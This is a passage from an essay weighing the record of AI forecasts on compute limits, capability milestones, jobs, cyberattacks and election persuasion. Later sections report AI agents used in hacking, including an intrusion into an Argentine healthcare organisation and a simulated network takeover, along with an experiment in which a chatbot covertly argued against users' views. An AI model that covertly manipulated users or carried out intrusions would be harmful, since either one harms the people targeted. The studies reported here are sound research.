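### Would anything physical stop the growth?

Every forecast of this kind assumes that developers can keep getting more computation. In 2024 the training computation of leading models was growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined four things that might stop it. These are its estimates of the largest training run that each would allow by 2030:

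| Limit | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power, across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits training because some steps have to wait for others to finish, however many chips a developer owns. Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected electricity to run short first, then chips.

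The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 chips, using about 27 megawatts. The training run forecast for 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, simpler arithmetic to double that saving, and training runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would divide the power needed by 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts. All American data centres were using about 20 gigawatts at the time.

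None of the four limits had stopped the growth by late 2026. If gw is right, the leading company lost about two years to trouble getting larger training runs to work, which isn't one of the four. A shortage of data hadn't stopped progress either, since OpenAI's loss fell fastest in 2026. But *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum forecast, predicts that human writing will run out around the end of the decade, and Patel and Han don't know how well AI-written text can replace it.

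Power and chips are harder to separate. In November 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with enough power. Large sites also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* contrasts xAI's Colossus, a 300-megawatt site built in 122 days, with Meta's Hyperion, which will need more than 1.5 gigawatts and take four to five years. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports another Epoch study that found the leading machine of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts if trends continued, and that power was more likely to be the problem than chips or money.

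Limits on power and chips are slowing the growth of AI computing power but have not stopped it so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* shows that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Companies would be unlikely to keep buying so many chips if they couldn't power most of them. I think the tightest limit now is probably the supply of buildings with enough power, followed closely by the supply of chips, but companies don't publish enough to be sure.

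A developer can increase training computation faster than chip sales grow only by using a larger share of the chips or training for longer, and neither can continue indefinitely. If training computation grew 3.6-fold a year from GPT-4's release in early 2023 until early 2027, and then only as fast as chip sales, the largest run at the end of 2030 would use about 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly two-thirds of what Epoch thought feasible.

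## How well have experts and forecasters predicted AI capabilities?

Most forecasts of AI come from asking people what they expect, rather than from estimating computing power as Cotra did in 2020. Researchers have polled AI scientists, run tournaments for skilled forecasters, and asked enthusiasts to predict scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI can do. Many of these forecasts were for dates that have now passed.

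### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, emailed scientists who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The 352 who replied estimated when AI would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel.

The blogger Scott Alexander scored the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. Six of the dates were too early and six too late. The experts expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right. They also gave a range for each milestone, and by Alexander's count only one range failed. They were 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

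This good result came mostly from the short-range forecasts. The longest forecasts had barely been tested by 2023, because an expert forecast for 2051 could count as an error only if the event had already happened.

Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same wording and mostly new experts. This time nine milestones came earlier than expected and none later. For eight of the nine, the experts had given less than a 10% chance of such an early date. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, an AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the experts expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and reached five more milestones, which the experts had thought were four to ten years away.

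Alexander suspects that many experts chose a number of years that sounded right for a fairly hard problem instead of estimating a date. An expert who always says "six years" will be off by one year if asked in 2016 about something that happens in 2023, but off by five if asked in 2022. The data partly fit this explanation. If every expert had answered this way, the typical predicted date would have moved six years later in the six years between the surveys, and it moved three.

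The experts' dates for human-level AI depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 2016 they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but when Grace asked about every occupation instead, they gave 2138. In her third survey, of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, the two dates were earlier, 2047 and 2116, but still 69 years apart. Such a large gap between answers to nearly the same question suggests that most of the experts had no settled view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with selection bias and anchoring.

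### The mathematics milestones

The experts' largest known errors are in mathematics:

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best students in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | – | 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | about 2045 | 2026 |
| Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | – | – | about 2050 | 2026 |

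The Putnam is an American contest for undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper, on which the best student had scored 90. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. One of them is the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month. (The move from 2037 to 2045 in the second row may only reflect a different way of combining the answers.)

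Under the 30% rule that Mullins used, a forecast made in 2016 for 2066 counts as correct if the event happens between 2051 and 2081. The theorems came 25 years before the start of that range. Of the six forecasts in the table, only the 2022 forecast for the Putnam narrowly meets the rule.

Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so by a strict standard, AI has arguably not yet solved a Millennium problem alone. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), people predict when an AI "operating independently" will solve one and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In one snapshot, only 17 people had answered, with a median of December 2035. But the human help does little to make a forecast of 2050 more plausible, since OpenAI's AI had solved hundreds of open problems the month before.

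Forecasters were also too cautious only a year before the proof. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey, known as LEAP, that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. The panel includes 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, as well as superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

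Many of those with low estimates argued that such work needs "deep conceptual breakthroughs", that known techniques can solve olympiad problems while these problems can take up a career, and that AI would need an entirely new design. Those with high estimates pointed to rising benchmark scores and to a remark by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the seven problems. The second group was more accurate about what AI could do, although Hassabis apparently meant a different problem, about the flow of fluids.

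The scoring may not reward them, however. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Alpöge's proof therefore cannot be recognised before late 2028, and recognition took seven years for the only Millennium problem solved earlier. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he cut his estimate for 2027 to 2% after finding this rule, while giving 40% for 2030. The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", and a panellist who thought that AI could never do such mathematics will score as well on it as one who had read the rules.

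### Experts against superforecasters

Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and they were rewarded for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on those questions.

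The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' median date had been 2035 and the experts' 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to this and to the scores AI achieved on three benchmarks:

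| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

One unlikely event proves little about a forecaster, and the four outcomes weren't independent, because underestimating how fast language models would improve lowers the forecasts for all four. The table is better read as showing one large error by both groups, with the superforecasters further off. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about one in 500.

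Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, partly because both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually did. So these forecasters did not underestimate new technology in general.

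Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy greatly, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend formula. The institute warns that the questions favored the formulas, since many concerned quantities that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen.

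### Forecasts one year ahead

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest invited its readers to predict the state of AI a year later, and 421 did. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
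|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2022, but they were also easier to make. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the organisers later updated the starting scores they showed. The model had already scored 24% on FrontierMath and about 72% on SWE-Bench. Anyone who answered late had to predict a rise of 16 points on FrontierMath instead of 38.

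The forecasters' written explanations suggest why their Cybench forecast was too low. Some focused on how hard the tasks were instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. On SWE-Bench, where the forecast was too high, many reasoned that companies were training their models for that test and that scores usually rise quickly once they pass the halfway mark. Epoch's analyst thinks those arguments were sound and is puzzled that the score stopped near 81%.

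People who expected human-level AI before 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but their predictions were no more accurate. Some people who expect human-level AI later also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, but doubt that the scores mean much. An accurate forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster is right about when human-level AI will arrive.

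The forecasters did worse outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had listed an out-of-date starting point of $4.7 billion. But tripling, the fastest growth that many of them assumed, would have raised even the correct starting point of $6.4 billion to only $19.2 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

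The revenue figures are an exception to what would otherwise be a consistent pattern, in which forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how fast people take it up. An earlier tournament on Metaculus fits the pattern better. Open Philanthropy (2023) scored 69 of its questions and found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers. Overall, the errors cancelled out. But some of the measures had little to do with AI progress, since the computing questions were partly about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

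### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The best-known forecast to prove too fast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding during 2027 and becomes far more capable than any human by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in early 2026 and found that the quantities they measured had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace.

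They got 65% by averaging within each category first, because seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace, including the prediction that AI agents would impress in demonstrations but fail in ordinary use. Some of these predictions were easy, and one was already true when they published it. The leading companies were closer together than the scenario predicted, with a lead of at most two months instead of three to nine.

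Company leaders have been further off. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a small website that tracks the "loudest" predictions about AI, had settled five by September 2026 and counted four as misses. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would soon write 90% of code. Five predictions chosen for their loudness aren't a fair sample, though. Amodei may also have been wrong mainly about the date, since AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies by late 2026.

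Kokotajlo's earlier record is better. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote the story *What 2026 Looks Like*. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that the story's technical predictions held up. Kokotajlo predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves while working on a problem, followed by agents, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run of 2024. Most of his predictions about politics and culture failed. Nardo attributes the technical successes to taking straight lines on graphs seriously even when the conclusions sounded like science fiction, and doubts that the method works for politics.

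### Cotra's predictions for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra published ten predictions for the year, in five pairs. Each pair had an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by December, and a harder one at about 20%. She checked them on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), her blog:

| Area | Task at 80% | Task at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon like a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not yet |
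| Organising | Children's party for 20: unclear | Wedding for 100: far off |
| Video | Coherent four-minute film: close | Festival-quality film of ten minutes: not yet |
| Game design | Passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Excellent text game or visual novel: not yet |
| Mathematics | Hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad: done | Paper fit for a top journal: arguably done |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. But her probabilities implied that about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones would be done by the end of December. By mid-August, AI had done three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, counting the doubtful cases. That is slightly ahead of her forecast but consistent with good judgement, and ten predictions are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

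The differences between the areas are more informative. Several AI systems scored 42 out of 42 at the July olympiad, while no one had reported an AI planning a whole wedding. Planning a wedding requires weeks of dealing with caterers, photographers and guests without a serious mistake, but no deep thought. Cotra says that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI.

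### How quickly the panel changed its mind

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel a few questions more than once, which shows how members' views change over time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026 on how important AI will be by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of those who answered both times changed their answer by no more than one point.

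The panel's near-term forecasts were soon out of date. One was for METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes 80% of the time. The best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months, roughly the long-run average. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a time horizon of 3.1 hours.

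In early 2026 the panel also predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median prediction was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July the institute thought AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the test, which is short of beating them but still sooner than any of those dates suggested.

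Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argued in advance that an early AI win would mean little, because the human score dates from 2024 and from different questions, many questions favour AI systems with quick access to data, and developers can keep entering until one of their systems does well by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, but these are fair points. They apply less to the Metaculus Cup, where people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places there in September.

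The panel still expects artificial general intelligence to be far off. In the spring survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists and, if that happens, expected the agreement in 2050. To qualify, an AI must outperform nine out of ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, in every such occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The next wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes and cybercrime rather than capabilities.

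### Do the errors run one way?

In most surveys since 2022, experts and superforecasters have underestimated how well AI would do on tests with clear answers, especially in mathematics. People who publish dramatic scenarios or run AI companies have more often expected advances sooner than they came. This is partly a selection effect, since people who expect little to happen have no reason to write a scenario.

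The questions are selected too. People build a benchmark when AI fails at a task but might soon succeed, and they prefer tasks that a computer can mark. Developers then train their models on similar tasks. Surveys ask about benchmarks on which people expect progress, because a question about a score that will stay at zero is uninteresting. A random sample of tasks from people's jobs would include far more work like planning weddings and far fewer olympiad problems, and forecasters might well have overestimated how AI would do on those tasks.

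How far ahead people forecast also matters, though not consistently. The one-year forecasts for 2025 missed by at most 20 percentage points, while the long-range mathematics forecasts missed by decades. But Kokotajlo did well five years ahead, and the experts of 2022 were wrong about the next three months. The better forecasts were based on measured trends, and the worst came from people judging how hard a task seemed. The order in which experts in 2022 expected AI to master tasks had almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) with the order in which it did. They expected it to master Angry Birds first and proving new theorems last.

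## Were the effects of AI on work and security foreseen?

Experts who thought AI wouldn't prove important theorems until the 2060s misjudged what AI could do. Forecasters can also predict an ability correctly but be wrong about its effects. Forecasts about jobs, cyberattacks and elections depend on both what AI can do and what effects that will have, and some are now old enough to check.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

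In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They started with 70 occupations they felt confident about. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the US Labor Department's job descriptions and gave an occupation a 1 if computers could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

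To cover the other occupations, Frey and Osborne used nine ratings from the department's database, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The ratings stood for three bottlenecks to automation: handling objects in cluttered places, creative work and social skills. They trained a statistical model on the ratings and the 70 labels, then used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. They classed any occupation above 0.7 as high risk, and these occupations accounted for 47% of the country's jobs in 2010.

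Frey and Osborne tested their model by training it on half of the labels and asking it to predict the rest. It scored almost 0.9 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. That shows the experts labelled occupations consistently, but not that the labels were right. The headline figure also depends heavily on the cut-off for high risk. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, calculated that a cut-off of 0.5 would have put 64% of workers at high risk, and a cut-off of 0.9 only 31%.

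Frey and Osborne gave the time span as "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", or roughly 2023 to 2033. They asked what computers could do, not what employers would do with them, so they did not forecast employment. But they also wrote that computers were likely to replace the high-probability occupations "relatively soon", so many readers understandably took 47% as a forecast of job losses.

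### What happened to the jobs

Coelli and Borland found that between 2013 and 2018 employment grew slightly more slowly in the high-risk occupations than in the others, by about 7.4% compared with 10.9%. Slower growth would be expected if the scores measured a real pressure on employment. But since 2003 economists had been grouping jobs by whether the work is routine and whether it is manual, and once Coelli and Borland accounted for these groups, the scores explained nothing more about employment growth. Routine office and sales jobs had grown by about 1%, and the other groups by 11 or 12%. The number of personal care aides, an occupation rated high-risk, had nearly doubled to more than two million.

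ITIF (2022), an American technology think tank, extended the comparison to 2021 and found a correlation of 0.26 between an occupation's estimated risk and its job losses. Risk therefore accounted for about 7% of the differences in job losses between occupations. The number of insurance underwriters had risen by 16.4%, although their occupation was among those rated most at risk.

The most recent test understates how well the ranking did. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) matched 70 occupations to employment figures for 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk occupations and 6% in the moderate-risk ones, while low-risk occupations did better than both. But the averages seem to count every occupation equally, however few people work in it. The small number of people working as models grew by 131%, and without that occupation, average employment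 in the high-risk group would also have fallen by about 6%. Some of the predictions were very good, since the number of telemarketers fell by 51% and of switchboard operators by 47%.

Frey and Osborne were further off about creative and social work, which they thought computers were unlikely to take over within a decade or two. They gave making a subtle joke as an example of a hard task. Broady and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people found ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as people's, and another in which language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, against 56% for people. Frey and Osborne suggested in their text that software engineers' work might soon be largely automatable, but their model put the chance of automation for application developers at only about 4%. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

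Their critics made similar mistakes. In 2019 Coelli and Borland objected to the label for accountants, partly because accountants interpret information. Economists usually considered that beyond AI, but AI can now interpret many kinds of information.

Even where AI became useful, jobs did not disappear at once. Broady and colleagues also found that employment rose by 4% between 2019 and 2024 in 38 occupations where Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, was most applicable, including writing, programming and customer service. Employment fell by about 1% in 35 occupations where Copilot was least applicable. However, these figures end before AI could carry out long tasks by itself.

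The American labour market was weak in late 2026 but had not collapsed. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026) put unemployment at 4.0% and reported that hiring had stalled. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, whereas US employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. The count is a rough guide at best, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and nobody counts the jobs they decided not to fill.

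AI has not caused mass unemployment in the thirteen years since the 47% estimate. But Frey and Osborne's longer time span runs until 2033, and the AI of 2026 can do far more than the AI of 2018, so the early tests can't show what will happen by then.

### The radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, distinguishes Hinton's prediction about what AI would be able to do from his advice, which assumed that hospitals would then need fewer doctors.

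The ten years in Hinton's prediction have now passed, and AI can read some kinds of image at least as well as specialists. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers than those without it, and had 44% fewer readings to do. Hinton was partly right, but no AI does all of a radiologist's job.

The advice was much worse. The Mayo Clinic has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expects the country's supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over the next 30 years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in Fortune, puts their average salary in 2025 at $571,000, which suggests that hospitals are not trying to do without them.

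The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that Hinton has since admitted he focused too narrowly on image analysis and overestimated the speed of change. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, choose scans and carry out procedures. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, points out in Knowable Magazine that even an AI that is more reliable than a human on average will make some mistakes the human would not, so someone has to judge its decisions.

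Higher productivity doesn't have to reduce employment. Suppose reading images takes 40% of a radiologist's time and AI halves it. The radiologist saves 20% of the working day and can handle 25% more patients (1/0.8 = 1.25). If doctors order 40% more scans because results are faster and better, hospitals will need 12% more radiologists, even though the AI works as promised. To predict employment, a forecaster in 2016 needed to estimate the demand for scans, and knowing about neural networks was little help with that.

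Hinton's advice also did harm. A doctor in training, writing in The New Republic, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Training a radiologist takes more than a decade, so a country that had followed the advice could not have quickly corrected the mistake.

### Cyberattacks

Outsiders can partly score the forecasts of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, because its analysts use fixed terms for probabilities. "Almost certain" means at least 95%, and "unlikely" means 25 to 35%. The NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024 and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*.

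| | January 2024 forecast | May 2025 forecast | November 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | More attacks, with more impact | More frequent and intense attacks | Marked rise in several sectors |
| Timing | Within two years | By 2027 | Since September 2026 |
| Methods | Existing ones, especially phishing | Existing ones, especially finding and exploiting flaws | Known weaknesses, exploited faster |
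| Attackers | All types, with states best placed for advanced uses | Most groups reuse commercial and open models | Attackers using cheap open models or illegally resold access |

The analysts correctly predicted that attacks would increase and that attackers would use existing methods. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports the NCSC's view that none of the weaknesses were new and that attackers had simply become faster, cheaper and more persistent. Despite Collingridge's dilemma, the NCSC had described this harm more than two years before the rise.

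In 2024 the analysts expected AI to help mainly with social engineering (deceiving people, for example with convincing fake emails). They thought it would give established criminal groups only a "minimal" improvement in their hacking tools. The attacks of autumn 2026 depended on software that automatically searches a target's systems for weaknesses. The 2024 forecast ran only to January 2026, so the attacks don't prove it wrong, but a company that used it to plan further ahead would have put too much effort into guarding against suspicious emails. The 2025 forecast correctly moved the emphasis to flaws in software.

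The analysts were also right in 2025 about the type of attacker. They expected only highly capable states to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, and most other groups to adapt models that anyone could buy or download. According to Martin, the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups are using the leading tool of this kind. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI. In one case, attackers chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina, gave an AI agent very basic instructions, and had a way in after 90 minutes.

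The first forecast's timing is harder to judge because the agency has published no count of AI-assisted attacks. The forecast's two years ended eight months before the marked rise began, but outsiders can't tell how far attacks had risen by then. Even the agency had trouble seeing the change as it happened. On 3 November 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that an "unprecedented rise" in incidents might come in the following months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, noted that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws that AI was uncovering. Three weeks later the agency said the rise had begun in September.

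The boldest judgement of 2025 was that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027, because skilled people would have to stay involved. The attack in Argentina doesn't refute this, since it used a familiar kind of weakness. But on 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help, although nobody was defending it. The NCSC responded that month with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The analysts therefore seem to have underestimated what AI would be able to do by 2027, whether or not criminals carry out such attacks by then. They had given such attacks about a 30% chance, so this is not a serious error. They had also written that "technical surprise is likely", which is honest, but they could use it to excuse almost any outcome.

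The agency that made the forecasts also decides whether attacks have risen, so all this scoring involves a conflict of interest. The agency's newer judgements should be easier for others to check. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) looks ahead to 2028. According to the agency's annual report, criminals are "highly likely" (80 to 90%) to have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by that year, a forecast that others can score as a hit or a miss.

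### Persuasion and the 2024 elections

More than half the world's population lived in countries that held national elections in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which about 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The Forum cited AI-generated fakes as one reason. Later that month, voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

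The flood of AI-generated disinformation that many people had feared did not come, and researchers who looked for damage afterwards found little. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) judged that half of the 78 examples were not meant to deceive anyone. Campaigns had used some of them to translate speeches. They argued that people could have produced the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the result of the American election. Small effects could have gone unnoticed, because it is very hard to isolate what changed a vote.

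The people who worried were right about AI's ability to persuade. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI persuaded people better than debating champions did, and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

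The effects AI has in experiments still depend on people taking part. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot, which for some of them covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This covert method could reach far more people than open persuasion, but eight weeks of it moved opinion by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 21 points, but if a campaign could get 2% of voters to have one, average opinion would move by only about 0.4 points (0.02 × 21).

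This suggests that getting voters' attention is harder than persuading them. The 2024 forecasters mostly worried about how cheaply AI could produce fakes, but voters already had more political material than they could read. The 2026 results don't rule out larger effects in future elections, especially if people start asking chatbots how to vote. They also come from experiments on policy opinions and donations, and few people change their party as readily as their view of one economic policy.

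### What official scenarios decline to predict

Governments have mostly avoided forecasts of this kind. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science published its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which describes five possible worlds but states that they are not predictions and gives no probabilities. The scenarios differ on five uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, who controls it and how widely people use it. In one, capable but fairly narrow AI automates enough work to cause unemployment and a public backlash. In another, called "Wild West", many groups run moderately capable systems and criminals have purpose-built tools. In a third, AI disappoints its investors.

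By late 2026 the world resembled parts of several scenarios. It had the cheap hacking tools of the "Wild West" scenario, but its most capable systems were well beyond the moderate ones described there. AI capabilities also exceeded those in the unemployment scenario, yet American unemployment was 4.0%. A reader who expected that scenario to happen as written would have expected the job losses to come with much weaker AI. The scenarios are still useful for testing whether a policy would work in different conditions, if readers are willing to combine the capabilities of one with the effects of another.

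The *International AI Safety Report*, written for about thirty governments by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is similarly careful. Its first edition, in January 2025, projected that if recent trends continued, developers would train some models by the end of 2026 with about 100 times the computation of the largest models of 2023. It did not commit to a forecast of what those models would be able to do, saying that progress might be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. The second edition, in February 2026, gave a similar range for the years to 2030. The report also described disagreement among economists about whether new jobs would make up for those that AI replaced, and left the choice of policies to governments.

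Such caution is reasonable when experts really disagree, but the NCSC faced much the same uncertainty and still attached probabilities to its judgements.
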